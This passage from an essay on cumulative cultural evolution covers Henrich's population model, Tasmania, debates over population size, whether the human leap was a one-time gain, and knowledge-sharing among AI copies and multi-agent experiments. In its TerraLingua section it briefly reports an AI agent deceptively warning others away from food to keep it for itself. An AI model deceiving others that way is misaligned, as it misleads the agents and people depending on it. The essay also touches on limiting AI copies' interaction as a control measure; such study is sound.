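The threshold near 0.5 is less of a discovery than it seems, because it follows from the model's arithmetic. If a loss has probability 0.4 and a gain of any kind has probability 0.6, the group gains 0.2 skills per step on average, or up to 1,000 over the whole simulation. If the probabilities are reversed, it never keeps more than a few. Lewis and Laland knew that fewer losses automatically meant more gains in this version, so they ran another in which the rates varied independently, and the loss rate still mattered most. But neither version simulates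 copying. The loss rate stands in for poor fidelity, and Lewis and Laland point out that nobody has measured the typical fidelity of social learning in different species. The rules also prevented simulated inventors from creating a complicated skill from scratch, which partly explains why invention had a weak effect.

### Henrich's equation

In the models so far, people either have a skill or lack it. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, treats skill as a quantity that can rise or fall, such as how straight a person can make an arrow. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. His equation has three inputs:

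- *N* is the number of people who learn from one another.
- *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the expert, so it is large for skills that are hard to copy.
- *β* is how much the copies differ from one another.

Most learners end up worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or a good idea. Henrich describes the spread of results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies 0.577*β* above its most common value, so the average learner ends up *α* − 0.577*β* below the expert. The expert was also well above average to begin with. The best of *N* people drawn from this distribution is expected to exceed the average by *β* ln *N*. The average skill therefore gains *β* ln *N* because everyone copies the expert, and loses *α* − 0.577*β* because they copy imperfectly:

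change per generation = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill rises when this is above zero, which means that

*N* > e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

The population needs about 620 learners for the skill to improve if *α*/*β* is 7, and about 1,670 if it is 8. Each further increase of 1 in this measure of difficulty multiplies the required number by about 2.7.

A fall in population can therefore push a hard skill into decline while an easier one goes on improving. The changes per generation below are in units of *β*:

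| People who learn from one another | Easier skill (*α*/*β* = 7) | Harder skill (*α*/*β* = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |

Henrich believes this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and fishing nets. Archaeologists have found Tasmanian bone tools from as early as 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer and then vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared at around the same time, although stone tools had been gradually improving.

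Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and puts *N* at 800 to 1,000, because children were not yet experts, older people rarely took up new practices, and men and women learned different skills. Before the flood, the Tasmanians had belonged to a much larger network. The equation would also explain why they did not reinvent what they had lost. A clever individual might reinvent a lost skill, but most of the next generation would copy it badly and it would fade again.

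Climate does not seem to be the reason, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived somewhere colder, ate similar food, and still had bows, nets and barbed spears. Making one of their arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Henrich assumes that all these people had the same mental abilities, so in his account only *N* differed. But the equation can also show the effect of a change in ability. Take the population of 1,000 that is losing the harder skill. If its members copied a little better, so that the typical copying error, *α*, fell by one-eighth, from 8*β* to 7*β*, the skill would start to improve by 0.48*β* per generation. Without better copying, the population would have to nearly triple, to about 2,700, to get the same improvement. Nobody has measured *α* or *β* for a real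 skill, however, so the example shows only how sensitive the model is, which may differ from how sensitive any human society was.

### Brains that grow with knowledge

These models hold the ability to learn fixed. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, describes a simulation in which that ability evolves. A larger brain can hold more knowledge, which helps its owner survive, but the larger brain itself makes survival less likely. Individuals can learn by themselves or from others. If they learn from others well enough, knowledge builds up in the group and makes a large brain more useful. Brains then evolve to be larger and can hold still more knowledge.

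This feedback started only when fidelity was high enough. When the simulation began with animals that already learned mostly from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity was above 0.85. When it began with animals that learned mostly alone, which Muthukrishna and colleagues consider more plausible, fidelity had to be close to 1. These figures may be too high, because the researchers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning. The figures also can't be compared directly with the threshold of 0.5 in the two-teacher example, because the models have different rules for what a learner copies and from whom.

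The threshold is higher because the first good copiers have little to copy, which is the start-up problem Henrich described. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) gives a related reason why so few species get past this stage. In its model, rough copying evolves more readily than accurate copying when learning alone is burdensome and rare, and it persists more easily when skills are simple and problems are easy. Many animals could therefore learn from one another without ever evolving the accuracy needed to accumulate knowledge.

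A similar feedback could work through population size. In the model from *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, some combinations of inventions let the land support more people, who then invent more. By Henrich's equation, though, this feedback is fairly weak. A thousand people can sustain skills with a difficulty (*α*/*β*) of up to 7.5. If those skills double the population, the limit rises to 8.2, and the next doubling adds only another 0.7.

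People can also improve fidelity without any change in their brains. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* notes that children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn by watching, sometimes while an adult slows the action down. Many herding societies teach more explicitly, and compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. A community that learns to teach better raises its own *p*, so it is hard to tell how much of the human advantage in copying evolved and how much is cultural.

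### Do larger populations have more complicated tools?

Henrich's model predicts that larger populations should have more complicated technology. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by comparing the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies, and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools. Hawaii had 275,000 people, about 250 times as many, and 71 kinds of tools, between five and six times as many. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found the same pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

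The results for hunter-gatherers are less favourable. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, a study of North American groups linked the variety of their tools to the risk of running out of food, a risk that specialised equipment may help reduce. This is awkward for a theory about human origins, since all our ancestors were hunter-gatherers when cumulative culture was beginning.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Two of the eight found the predicted link. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt those two results, one of which comes from a study Collard co-authored, because larger societies usually have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can master a difficult craft through practice, even if few other people are learning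 it. Causation could also run the other way, because better fishing tools can feed more people.

They are equally sceptical about Tasmania. Bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If that is right, the Tasmanians lost an easy skill and kept hard ones, the opposite of what the equation predicts. Henrich, however, calls the canoes crude rafts that women sometimes had to tow by swimming. He also mentions a suggestion that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. He replies that they would still have lacked tools that people in similar places had. But if the Tasmanians never developed those tools,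 that is weaker evidence for his model than if they had lost them.

Another objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the best person available. Vaesen and colleagues say that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where learners copy only a parent, or copy whatever is most common, population size doesn't affect skill. Henrich had considered a case where some learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents. Skills then change more slowly, but the population needed for them to improve is the same. His result therefore holds even when many people learn from their parents, as long as some also seek out experts.

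The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich calls a skill complex if it is hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which is based on how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. They found that population size had a much more limited role.

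Henrich, Boyd and others defended the models in a reply later in 2016. Their best answer is that *N* includes everyone who learns from one another, so a group's head count is the wrong number to test. A small band that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a very large pool of learners. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* supports the general idea that the population size relevant to culture can differ from a census, for example when many people copy the same person. But defenders can use this answer to dismiss almost any negative result unless someone also measures the contact between groups.

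### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid that problem by controlling who learns from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players could make an arrowhead or a fishing net, which was harder, and could look at what others in their group had made. Larger groups lost less of the knowledge they started with, improved their designs more often and were more likely to keep both skills. These results are close to what Henrich's equation predicts, although the experiment lasted a single session rather than generations.

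*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite. Participants made paper planes after seeing planes made by one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over successive generations only when each participant saw one person's work. Those who saw more planes had access to better ones, but apparently could not keep track of them well enough to pick out the useful features. Even with one person to learn from, participants improved no more than people who worked alone.

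These results suggest that a larger group helps only if its members can recognize good solutions and learn them. If so, greater individual ability would increase the benefit of a larger population. The experimental evidence that accurate transmission helps is also more consistent than the evidence that larger groups help. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of laboratory work, reports that techniques are more likely to accumulate when participants can teach or talk to one another.

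### What the cultural explanation implies about small gains

Many population tests have failed, but this does not weaken the case for fidelity. If children learned only from their parents, population size would drop out of Henrich's equation, and skill would fall by *α* − 0.577*β* each generation unless practice or invention made up the loss. Accurate copying would then matter even more, because learners could not offset their mistakes by copying an exceptional expert.

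In these models, culture makes the effect of a small cognitive gain vast, but some gains matter more than others. Someone who gets slightly better at solving problems, but not at copying or teaching, may make a few extra discoveries that soon disappear, while someone who gets slightly better at copying can help preserve everyone's discoveries. A general gain in intelligence could both produce more discoveries and help preserve them, if Osiurak is right that understanding helps people copy.

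The models cannot settle whether the human gain was small. Herrmann's team found a wide gap in copying between toddlers and chimpanzees, which may be exaggerated but hardly suggests that the two species differ only slightly in this ability. Our ancestors may have crossed the threshold through one slight improvement and then evolved much better copying once there was more to learn. They may equally have needed a large improvement just to reach it.

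The size of a gain is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we also know how far away the threshold is. With two teachers per learner, a skill is certain to die out at a fidelity of 0.45, but raising fidelity to 0.55 lets a third of the population keep it. If fidelity rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the skill still dies out, and a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 only increases the share of people who have it from 94 to 99 per cent.

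## Was the start of cumulative culture a gain that can happen only once?

Once nearly everyone in a population can hold on to a skill, copying it more accurately adds little. Crossing the threshold at which a species can first accumulate knowledge may therefore have been a one-time gain. If so, we could not infer from the human leap what a further gain in intelligence would do.

### Steps from zero to one

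Vinding thinks humans have taken two steps beyond chimpanzees that nobody can repeat. Humans have symbolic language, with which they build theories about the world, and technology that each generation improves. He calls these steps from zero to one because chimpanzees have neither. Astronomers already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a cleverer mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Biologists can refine the theory of evolution but can't discover it again. He makes the same point about energy. Our ancestors once used only the energy they digested, then began to harvest it from their surroundings, and harvesting more would be a difference of degree.

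However, most of human impact comes from differences of degree that arose after cumulative culture began. People had been accumulating knowledge for hundreds of thousands of years before they started to farm, and their energy use has risen 20,000-fold since then. Even if nobody can repeat the start of cumulative culture, later improvements can still make an enormous difference.

Vinding's argument is stronger against the idea that a single machine could suddenly leap ahead. He thinks human growth came from many people and their tools improving one another, and he doubts that a change to one AI's "brain" would let it outpace everyone else. This claim is about how fast and how concentrated growth will be, so it could be true even if AI eventually changed the world more than humans have.

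### Can human minds already understand everything?

Some writers go further and argue that human thought has no higher level to reach. Vinding quotes Robin Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already have sciences of the mind, so they can understand a good deal about minds much stronger than their own. The technologist Ramez Naam gives the extreme example of a computer built around a star. We can already calculate how much computing it could do, and the speed of light would limit how quickly it could communicate with others like it.

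This kind of understanding is real but offers little protection. A chess player may know exactly how a program chooses its moves and still lose every game to it, because predicting all of its moves would require playing as well as it does.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, and that any remaining differences between minds are matters of speed and memory, which technology can supply. He points out that gradual improvement sometimes makes a system universal all at once. For example, a script with a sign for each word needs a new sign for every new word, but an alphabet can spell words nobody has thought of yet. Becoming universal would be a small change with a vast effect, and it could happen only once. Children seem to make a similar jump when they realise that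 every number has a next one, an inference that the chimpanzee Ai never showed.

Yudkowsky discusses a fictional version of the idea, the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002). Under this theorem, a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable, which is why Egan's future has no superintelligences. Yudkowsky traces the idea to the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, which implies that one simple kind of machine can imitate any other computer if it has enough time and memory.

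He replies that some people probably can't understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Such a person, if immortal and never bored, could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, but would still not understand linear algebra. The simulation would also be so slow that the theoretical ability to do it has little practical value. If a brain performs a million billion simple operations a second (estimates vary widely) and the person performs one, simulating one second of von Neumann's thought would take about 32 million years.

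Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would also count as universal in this sense. That is less convincing, because the argument relies on humans' ability to follow arbitrary written rules, and nobody can train a mouse to do that. But even if he is wrong about the mouse, being able to understand something eventually is very different from understanding it in time to use it.

A last version of the argument is that human-level abstraction may be enough to develop every technology that matters. Yudkowsky concedes that every future technology we can imagine seems within our grasp. This is weak evidence, though, because we could hardly imagine a technology that was beyond our grasp.

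### Yudkowsky's argument with himself

The case that accumulation was a one-time gain is stronger, and Yudkowsky argues it out as an exchange between two sides.

He first argues that better brains can't explain all of the difference in impact between humans and chimpanzees, because humans are also far more numerous and communicate far better. He compares this to a portfolio of shares and bonds that returned 20 per cent last year, where the more the shares earned, the less the bonds can have earned. The lost explorers and the growth since farming began support his argument, because in both cases people with the same brains got different results.

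The other side answers that the causes work together. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra in a million years. Nobody can run that experiment, but the chimpanzees Viki and Nim learned little from years of human teaching.

The first side then says that speech and writing still changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries. If being able to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, humans have crossed it and no one can cross it again. There is good evidence that humans crossed it, but this side is assuming that no similar threshold lies ahead.

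Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold, though he does not present this figure as a measurement. People have to put their knowledge into words, while AI systems might transfer whole skills, like thousands of telepathic Einsteins. A commenter on the online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* offers a reason to think the figure is low: if our ancestors had been much better at passing on knowledge, they would have taken over the world earlier, so humans should be barely good enough. This argument assumes that they took over as soon as they could. But about 24,000 generations passed between the first stone tools too complex for one person to invent and the first farms, which gave natural selection plenty of time to improve the abilities involved.

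### Does the first 1 per cent bring most of the benefit?

Another argument that the gain can happen only once accepts that humans share knowledge badly but denies that this matters, because going from no sharing to 1 per cent might help far more than going from 1 per cent to 99. Yudkowsky says that, if so, a thousand minds that share a little could beat a hundred million that share nothing, but a thousand that share perfectly could not beat a hundred million that share a little.

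He gives no formula, but a simple one produces both results. Suppose each of *N* thinkers does one unit of thinking and receives a share *s* of everyone else's. The most that any of them can build on is

1 + *s*(*N* − 1).

| Thinkers | Share of others' work that reaches each | Units of thinking each can build on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
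| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | 99 million |

For the hundred million, raising sharing from zero to 1 per cent multiplies the total by a million. Raising it from 1 to 99 per cent multiplies the total by only another 99, which is still a large increase.

The result also depends on what "sharing" means. In the formula, it means how much of other people's work reaches each thinker. If it means the chance that a skill survives each handover, the chain of teachers from the last section applies, and a skill reaches 1/(1 − *p*) people on average. Raising *p* from 0 to 1 per cent then increases the average from 1 person to 1.01, while raising it from 1 to 99 per cent increases it to 100, with nearly all the benefit coming as *p* approaches 100 per cent. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) presents a model in which what a population learns over generations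 rises smoothly with its members' capacity to communicate, but not in proportion. We can't say whether the first 1 per cent of sharing brought most of the benefit without knowing which model fits human knowledge.

Finally, Yudkowsky argues from history that if the first bit of sharing had brought most of the benefit, the printing press should not have mattered much, yet the gains that followed it seem much larger than those from speech or writing. This is some evidence, but it is again hard to tell how much of the gains came from printing. China was printing books from carved wooden blocks by the ninth century, and Gutenberg's press came about three centuries before the Industrial Revolution, so printing can't have been enough by itself.

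Yudkowsky himself says that every gain is one-time in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. He accepts that humans crossed some thresholds but is extremely sceptical that none remain, because humans lack several abilities a machine might have, such as expanding onto new hardware or rewriting their own source code. He also admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains. His list makes it plausible that further thresholds exist, but it doesn't show how much anyone would gain by crossing them.

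### What copying changes

Copying was a thought experiment for Yudkowsky in 2013 and is now routine. A language model stores what it learned in training in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has the file of parameters can run a second copy with the same knowledge. Transmission fidelity for this kind of knowledge is practically 1, whereas a human expert may spend years training a successor who ends up less skilled.

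Copies can also pool what they learn. In ordinary training, many machines hold the same model and work through different examples. Each machine calculates how the parameters should change, the machines average these changes, and every copy applies the average. Each copy therefore benefits from examples that only the others processed. This works because the copies have the same structure and starting point, and you can't simply average parameter changes between models with different structures.

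Most AI agents (models that take actions, such as running programs, over many steps) cannot yet automatically share what they learn during a task with other copies of themselves. Developers usually leave a model's parameters fixed after training, so what an agent learns during a task exists only in the text it is working from. Other copies do not get it unless someone passes on that text or trains on it.

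The number of copies matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people, partly because better models need less computing power. If that continues, the last row of the table is more relevant to AI than the comparison between a thousand perfect sharers and a hundred million poor ones.

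*How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that language was probably a one-time step and that AI may end up as a population of geniuses rather than something incomprehensible. It acknowledges that such a population would have great advantages, but adds that people could keep the copies from interacting freely and still get useful work out of them. That precaution is more useful if AI's power comes from many minds building on each other's knowledge than if it comes from a single very intelligent mind.

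### Can AI agents accumulate knowledge?

An early positive result came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave simple agents three tasks: guessing a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals on a small grid in the right order, and finding a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. Each new agent learned alongside the best agent of the previous generation, which it could watch all the time at first and then less and less.

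On each task, a series of generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience. In one version, every generation started with random parameters and learned through a full training run. On the digit task, after one round of accumulation, these agents outperformed a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations combined.

Some of this improvement did not come from culture. An agent trained for a long time tends to get stuck in its early habits, so a new generation benefits simply from starting fresh. Resetting part of an agent's network also helped, but resetting and accumulation together worked better than either alone. Cook and colleagues also had to carefully balance copying and exploring. In the version where agents adapted without changing their parameters, the agents first practised with an artificial expert that made deliberate mistakes. They relied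 on copying and accumulated less if the expert made too few mistakes, and did not learn to copy if it made too many.

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) comes closer to accumulation through shared learning. Four small language models solved mathematics problems and checked one another's answers. A solution entered a common store only if all the other models approved it, and each model then trained on the stored solutions. Their average scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, 2.9 to 6.5 points more than with the best method in which a model learned alone.

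Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time. With the full system, the four models' average score rose from 41.5 to 54.8 per cent. Removing the parameter updates reduced the final score to 45.5 per cent, and removing the common store reduced it to 49.6 per cent. Without the checking, the models fell to 37.8 per cent, below their starting score, presumably because they were now learning one another's mistakes. So accurate copying is not enough if nobody filters what the group copies. Mathematics is unusually well suited to this filtering, since a model can often check an answer that it could not have found.

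Inventing something can also take more ability than learning it from others. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models treated a fictional alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the list of remedies, and every character they sent used up time. When time was short and the pairs could discuss tactics between rounds, the stronger models invented compressed languages that outsiders could not read. Weaker models such as Qwen3-32B never did. But a weaker model that replaced one member of an experienced pair could learn the language by watching it in use, without seeing the discussions that had defined it. The bees and chimpanzees with the puzzle boxes likewise learned a technique that they had not found alone. A mixed group can therefore have skills that most of its members could not have invented.

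### Large groups that accumulate little

Other experiments have let AI agents interact in a society without intervening, with less impressive results. In *TerraLingua* (2026), 20 agents started out on a grid where they had to find food and could have offspring. Each lived for at most 100 time steps but could leave texts for later agents to find. Some texts developed over time, including a series that began with offers to cooperate and grew into a detailed plan for sharing energy. Others were less helpful. For example, one agent warned that there was little food in the south because it wanted to keep that area for itself.

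The ability to inherit texts did not help these populations survive. Populations whose agents could write texts but could not see existing ones lasted 2,251 time steps on average, compared with 1,671 for those whose agents could see them, even though they had less division of labour and were more aggressive. The researchers suggest that they lasted longer because the agents had less to keep track of. Populations that the researchers encouraged to be creative wrote the most per agent but neglected to look for food, and died out after about 108 steps. The researchers ran each version only five times, so the averages are rough, and they relied on a language model to judge which texts were new and which built on earlier ones.

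The outcome can also depend on the model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give up resources to benefit one another. The more successful half survived each round and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and did not change reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents. These models are now old, but the result shows that a group can pass on worse habits as well as better ones.

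Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, is a much larger test. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no agents kept a lasting influence there and no stable consensus formed. It concluded that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialization without a shared memory. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) gives a mechanical reason. An agent keeps almost nothing of what others wrote, so each time it returns to the site, it processes the posts as if for the first time. The agents may come to use more of the same words without learning anything from one another. In terms of Henrich's equation, Moltbook has a very large *N* and hardly any copying.

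### How much is lost at each handover

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives the best measurement of the room for improvement. Liu built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one of them, an agent has to discover that it must set two dials to match the pattern on some lamps and then press two buttons in the right order. An agent that knows nothing nearly always fails, while one given the rules in 300 characters nearly always succeeds, so a perfect note fits in the space allowed.

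Liu compared one agent that played eight games and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one game and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. After eight generations, the chain did only about as well as the single agent had after two and a half to four games.

Two further versions show where the knowledge went. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol in later games, on the ten games where its chain lost the most:

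| What each agent starts with | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of earlier games | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played the earlier games itself. Most of the loss of knowledge came from summarizing earlier summaries. When a rule takes several games to work out, an agent doesn't know it after the first game, so it leaves the observations that would have revealed the rule out of its notes. Telling the agents to write better notes did not solve this. The two strongest models lost a smaller share of what they had learned than the other four, but still lost a good deal on games that took them several tries to work out.

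Liu also measured something that nobody has measured for human or animal cultures in general, the fidelity of each step. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a rule that was correct in one note was correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time. If a share *x* of the rules is in the notes, gains and losses balance when

0.11*x* = 0.14(1 − *x*),

which gives an *x* of 56 per cent. The real notes levelled off at about 50 per cent. By the same calculation, a fidelity of 95 per cent would raise the limit to 74 per cent, and with perfect fidelity the notes would eventually contain every rule. So in these games, most of the benefit of accurate transmission was still to come.

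These are small artificial games, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work. People may also be better than today's models at writing such notes. Liu describes an earlier experiment by Tessler and others that arranged people in chains of eight to learn video games they had never seen. Each person could die only twice in a game, and then wrote advice for whoever came next. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives, although those games may have been easier to explain. But a person can't inherit everything a predecessor saw and did, whereas an AI agent can read the complete record before it starts.

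## Do small differences in ability between people lead to large differences in results?

Any comparison between humans and chimpanzees mixes differences in brains with differences in culture. People who grow up in the same society differ much less in both, since they have nearly the same brain design and can learn from the same books. If a slight advantage in ability has large effects, some of those effects should show up in people's careers. Most studies that look for them measure ability by rank on a test.

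### Children who took a college entrance test

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Very able children nearly all score close to the maximum on ordinary school tests, so those tests don't measure the differences between them. Stanley therefore gave 12- and 13-year-olds in the top 3 per cent at school the SAT, which American students usually take at about 17 to apply to college. Most of the children hadn't studied algebra formally, so they had to reason their way through much of the mathematics section.

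Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, followed the first three groups of children to the age of 33:

| Years of testing | Children | Rank for their age | Share with a doctorate by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | 2,188 | Top 1 in 100 | About 25% |
| 1976–1979 | 778 | Top 1 in 200 | Just over 30% |
| 1980–1983 | 501 | Top 1 in 10,000 | At least 50% |

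Doctorates here include law and medical degrees, and the last figure covers only children who qualified through mathematics. About 1 per cent of Americans had a doctorate, so a two-hour test at age 12 identified children who were 50 times as likely as average to earn one.

The three groups grew up at slightly different times, which could explain some of the difference between them. So Lubinski and Benbow also compared the top quarter of the first two groups, who averaged 620 in mathematics, with the bottom quarter, who averaged 455. The top quarter earned more doctorates and patents, had higher incomes and more often won tenure at a top-50 American university. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report the same pattern for scientific publications, using mathematics and verbal scores together. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, but there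 was no point beyond which a higher score stopped helping.

The rates are highest among the top 1 in 10,000. About 15 per cent of them had a patent and 24 per cent had a peer-reviewed publication, while about 1 per cent or less of the population has either one. In a similar group that Duke University identified, the figures were 9 and 39 per cent. In the first group, 7.5 per cent had tenure at a major research university. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports a figure of 4.1 per cent for the two less selective groups, who were older by then and had had more time to earn tenure.

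Lubinski and Benbow also say that more than a third of the whole range of ability lies within the top 1 per cent, because IQs in that group run from about 137 to over 200. This figure deserves little weight, because fewer than one person in ten billion would reach 200 on the bell curve that defines modern IQ scores. Scores that high mostly come from an older method, which divided a child's mental age by the child's real age. The children's learning speeds are better evidence that the differences are large, because speed, unlike IQ, has a ratio scale. Those who scored at least 500 before the age of 13 could complete a year-long high school course in a three-week summer programme, and those who scored at least 700 could get through at least twice as much.

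A single test can also miss talented people. Lewis Terman, who began an earlier study of gifted children in the 1920s, rejected Luis Alvarez and William Shockley because they scored below his cut-off on a largely verbal test. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

### How a weak link produces large differences at the top

Test scores predict income much less well than these results might suggest. In 2007 Tarmo Strenze combined the results of many long-term studies and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between intelligence in youth and later income. People who scored 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) above the mean therefore had incomes that were, on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean, and test scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in income.

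The two findings are compatible because a weak correlation can produce large differences in how often rare outcomes occur. Suppose that getting a patent depends on a mixture of ability, drive, opportunity and luck, that this mixture follows a bell curve, and that only people in the top 1 per cent of it get a patent. If the mixture's correlation with the test at 13 is 0.34, about 15 per cent of the top 1 in 10,000 on the test will get a patent, which is the rate Lubinski and Benbow report. Yet the test accounts for less than an eighth of the variation in the mixture. The large ratios in the study are real, but they can arise without ability having an unusually powerful effect on any one person.

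Some of the effect may also come from how schools treat children with high scores. A reader's comment on *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, in the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, quotes the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95 per cent of the participants in one of these studies had some form of accelerated schooling. The researchers aimed to help the children as well as study them, and Lubinski and Benbow themselves say that enough special teaching improves the chances of an exceptional career.

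*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) answers part of this objection. It followed 1,586 of the participants for more than 25 years and compared only people whose highest degrees were at the same level. Within each level, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, so getting into graduate school doesn't fully explain their advantage. Their higher scores could still have brought them better teachers or more encouragement.

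Family also matters a great deal. Alex Bell and colleagues linked American patent and tax records and found that children of parents in the top 1 per cent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents with below-median incomes. Mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of this gap. Schooling also raises IQ itself, by one to five points for each extra year, as Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018. So people in the same society do not share its culture equally, and some of what looks like an effect of ability comes from what other people taught them.

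### When one performer can serve everyone

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how a small difference in talent can lead to a large difference in pay. His theory requires that customers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and that a performer can serve more customers at little extra cost. In a lecture on superstars, Autor (2026) makes the related point that employers can't combine many workers into one "super-worker", so earnings can be far more unequal than ability.

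Suppose a hundred towns each have one singer and 1,000 listeners. A listener would pay $10 to hear an ordinary singer and $10.50 to hear the best one. While all singing is live, the best singer earns $10,500 a night and the others earn $10,000. Then someone invents recordings that sound as good as a concert and cost nothing to copy. Ordinary singers compete with one another until their recordings are almost free, so the best singer can charge just under 50 cents for hers. She sells one to each of the 100,000 listeners and earns almost $50,000, while the other 99 singers earn almost nothing.

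The listeners' total enjoyment, measured by what they would be willing to pay, has risen only from $1,000,500 to $1,050,000. That is about 5 per cent, which is also about how much better the best singer is than the second-best. If she retired, the second-best singer would take over the whole market and the listeners would lose that 5 per cent. The superstar market has turned a small difference in ability into a vast difference in income, but only a small proportional difference in output.

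The economist Robert Frank applies the idea to company bosses. If one of two candidates would raise profits by 3 per cent at a company that earns $10 billion a year, choosing that candidate is worth $300 million, which is a lot of money but still only 3 per cent of profits. Real differences between leading executives may be much smaller. Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise a company's value by only 0.016 per cent, even though the top one earned more than five times as much.

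Their estimate assumes that companies pay for talent, which is not always true. In *Superstars and Top Inequality* (2015), Acemoglu cites evidence that companies without effective boards reward their chief executives more for luck, such as a change in the price of oil. Luck can also decide who becomes a star, because a market that magnifies small differences in quality also magnifies small accidents at the start. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts divided more than 14,000 people into groups and let them download songs by unknown bands. Participants could see only their own group's download counts. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the order of the rest varied a great deal between groups.

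### When every task has to go right

Michael Kremer's O-ring model, from 1993, does allow a small improvement to cause a large rise in output. He named it after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and destroyed the whole vehicle. In its simplest form, a product needs *n* separate tasks, and a mistake in any of them makes it worthless. If each worker does a task correctly with probability *q*, the probability of a good product is

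*q*^*n*.

| Number of tasks | Success when *q* = 0.95 | Success when *q* = 0.99 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 1.04 times |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 1.5 times |
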